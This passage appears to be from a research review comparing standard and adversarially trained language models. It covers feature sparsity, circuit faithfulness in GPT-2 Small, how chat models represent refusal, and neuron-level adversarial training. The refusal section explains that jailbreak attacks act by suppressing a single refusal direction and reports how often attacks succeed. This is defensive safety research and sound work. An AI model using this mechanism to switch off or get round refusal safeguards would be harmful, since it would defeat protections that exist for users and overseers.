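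*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares the internals of a standard language model and an adversarially trained one on a task that both can do, so that the comparison is fair. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model has to work out who receives something. For example, the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". The standard model preferred the right name in 99.6% of prompts and the adversarially trained one in 99.4%.

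In the second task, Greater-Than, the model is given a starting year and must predict the last two digits of a later one. The score is the probability of later years minus the probability of all others. The standard model scored 0.671 and the adversarially trained one scored 0.442. Elimadi trained six adversarial versions with different settings, and the more robust ones generally scored lower. This resembles the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers, but the first task shows that the loss doesn't affect every ability equally.

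### Fewer active features

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on activations from about two thirds of the way through each model. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which an average of 32 were active per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model. The difference is small but exceeds the variation between three training runs of each autoencoder, and it agrees with the ResNet-18 results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

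All six adversarially trained models had a lower error than the standard model, but their error wasn't closely related to their robustness. The fourth most robust model had the lowest error of the six, and the third most robust had the highest.

The number of features active on the name task followed robustness more closely. At the relevant words, 1,612 features were active in the standard model and 1,196 in the most robust one, 26% fewer. The count includes every feature that was active in at least one prompt, so it could fall because each prompt activates fewer features or because different prompts share more of them.

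Both autoencoders used nearly all of their 12,288 features, so this result doesn't show that the model as a whole represents fewer features. It is therefore weaker than the result from Elimadi's toy models, which dropped weak features altogether.

He also estimated how much each active feature contributed to the choice of name. The top 276 features accounted for 90% of the total in the adversarially trained model, compared with 343 in the standard one. These are similar shares of the active features (23% and 21%), so the contributions were about equally concentrated in both models.

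### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a part of a network that can carry out a task largely by itself. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 blocks of neurons. Elimadi treated these as the nodes of a graph with 32,491 connections, or edges. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had traced the name task in the original GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads.

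Faithfulness, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines it, is how well a circuit replicates the behaviour of the whole model. Elimadi measured it with pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted by swapping the two names. He gave the circuit's edges their values from the clean prompt and all other edges their values from the corrupted one. If Y is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, then

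faithfulness = ( Y with the circuit − Y corrupted ) / ( Y clean − Y corrupted )

Suppose the whole model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on the clean prompt and 4 points below it on the corrupted prompt. A circuit that scores the right name 2 points above the wrong one has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%.

A circuit can contain most of the right parts and still fail this test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes one with at least 90% of the known components for the name task but 0% faithfulness. Faithfulness also depends on the circuit's size, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, recommends measuring it at many sizes.

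Elimadi ranked the edges by their estimated effect on Y, using gradients along a path much as conductance does for neurons. He then tested circuits of increasing size and recorded the first one to reach each level:

| Faithfulness | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
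| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The sizes he tested roughly double at each step, so the true numbers may be as low as about half those reported. At 95%, the standard model needs between 8,001 and 16,000 edges, and the adversarially trained one needs between 1,001 and 2,000.

The contrast is smaller than the table suggests. With 1,000 edges, faithfulness was 87% in the standard model and 91% in the adversarially trained one, so the two fall on either side of 90% but differ by only four points. The adversarially trained model reached 97% with 2,000 edges but fell back to 92% with 4,000, since additional edges can also push towards the wrong name. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the comparison would be 16,000 edges against 8,000.

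The direction of the result holds across models. Four of the six adversarially trained models passed Elimadi's check that their robustness wasn't limited to weak attacks, and all four needed at most 2,000 edges at both 90% and 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 and 2,000. But Elimadi compared the first four with the same standard model, used a single set of 200 prompts, and didn't measure how much standard models vary between training runs.

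Above 87%, the standard model's faithfulness rises very slowly, which suggests that the rest of its behaviour depends on thousands of weak connections. Feature purification would remove such connections, which would explain the smaller circuits, but Elimadi didn't check whether attacks act through these connections. Running the attack while holding them at their clean values would test this.

GPT-2 Small is also tiny by current standards, and researchers already knew circuits for both tasks. On Greater-Than, the adversarially trained model again needed fewer edges at 95% (2,000 versus 8,000), but it performs that task less well, which may be why its circuit is smaller.

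### How chat models represent refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Much of this behaviour depends on a single direction in activation space, not a single neuron. This direction, called the refusal feature, separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) found that four different attacks shifted activations along the refusal direction in three chat models. In GoogLeNet, by contrast, the most influential filter usually differed from image to image. When the researchers restored the chat models' activations along the refusal direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly failed. However, that value itself signals that a request is harmful, so restoring it could bring back refusals even if an attack had worked in some other way.

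They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests while the feature was missing, so that the models had to learn to use other signals. As a control, they trained on the same examples with the feature left in place. Here are the success rates averaged over the four attacks:

| Model | Before training | Trained with the feature in place | Trained with the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 17% | 8% |
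| Mistral 7B | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 26% | 9% |

The examples were the same, so the further drop in the last column comes from removing the feature during training. After this training, refusals also depended much less on the original direction than after embedding-space or latent adversarial training. The remaining failures often involved prompts very different in style from those Yu and colleagues used to compute the feature.

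Latent adversarial training had a different effect in Llama 2 7B. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and calculated how much of the difference lay along a few main directions:

| Training | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49% | 5% |
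| Adversarial training on embeddings | 44% | 5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% |

Embedding-space training changed the representation of refusal little, while latent training concentrated about three quarters of the difference in two directions. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread refusal across more directions. The latent-trained model's refusals also depended more on its main direction than the other two models' refusals did on theirs, so the concentration can be a weakness.

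The two studies' results probably differ because their training methods did. Yu and colleagues removed one known feature, which forced the models to learn alternatives. Abbas and colleagues perturbed the fourth layer in whatever direction raised the loss, so their training did not specifically discourage reliance on the model's main refusal direction.

### Neurons in language models

The most direct evidence on neurons comes from He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They turned Pythia 1.4B, a small language model, into a classifier of film reviews and gave it latent adversarial training. To save computation, they calculated the perturbations on a copy of the model without some of its neurons, then used them to train the full model. If the perturbations still worked on the full model, the training should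 make it robust to text attacks:

| Neurons removed from the copy | Successful text attacks after training |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25%, lowest activation times gradient | 33% |
| 50%, lowest activation times gradient | 89% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 95% |
| 25%, chosen by activation difference | 97% |

Without any defence, 97% of attacks succeeded. Useful perturbations therefore don't require every neuron, but it matters which ones are missing. Ranking neurons by activation differences worked no better than choosing at random, which fits the evidence from images that how much a neuron's activation changes is a poor guide to its importance. But removing the wrong neurons may simply have damaged the copy, so the result doesn't prove that attacks act through the neurons He and colleagues kept.

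Those neurons were mostly in the early and middle layers. In GoogLeNet, nearly all the filters that best countered an attack when restored were in late layers. This doesn't show that text attacks act in earlier layers than image attacks, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. The first measured which neurons are needed to compute a perturbation, while the second measured which filters carry its effect.

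Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training protects a language model only in a small region around each training example. Such models can still fail on ordinary requests worded differently from the training data. Roth and colleagues found a similar limit in image classifiers, which become steadier only near real images.

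Several of the main findings from image networks have no direct counterpart yet:

| Finding in image networks | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Training on one-step attacks can fail against multi-step attacks | Same result in GPT-2 Small |
| Performance on clean inputs falls | Depends on the task |
| Autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately | Same direction in GPT-2 Small, but a small effect |
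| Activations in deep layers move less under attack | Untested for individual neurons |
| Attacks strengthen some neurons and weaken others | Shown for the refusal direction, untested for individual neurons |
| Neurons respond to more recognisable patterns | Untested |

Elimadi's two models would be a good starting point because they differ only in their training and he plans to release them. Researchers could compute the sensitivity ratio of every neuron in both models, using the same text and embedding budget, and check whether the gap between the models grows or shrinks from layer to layer.
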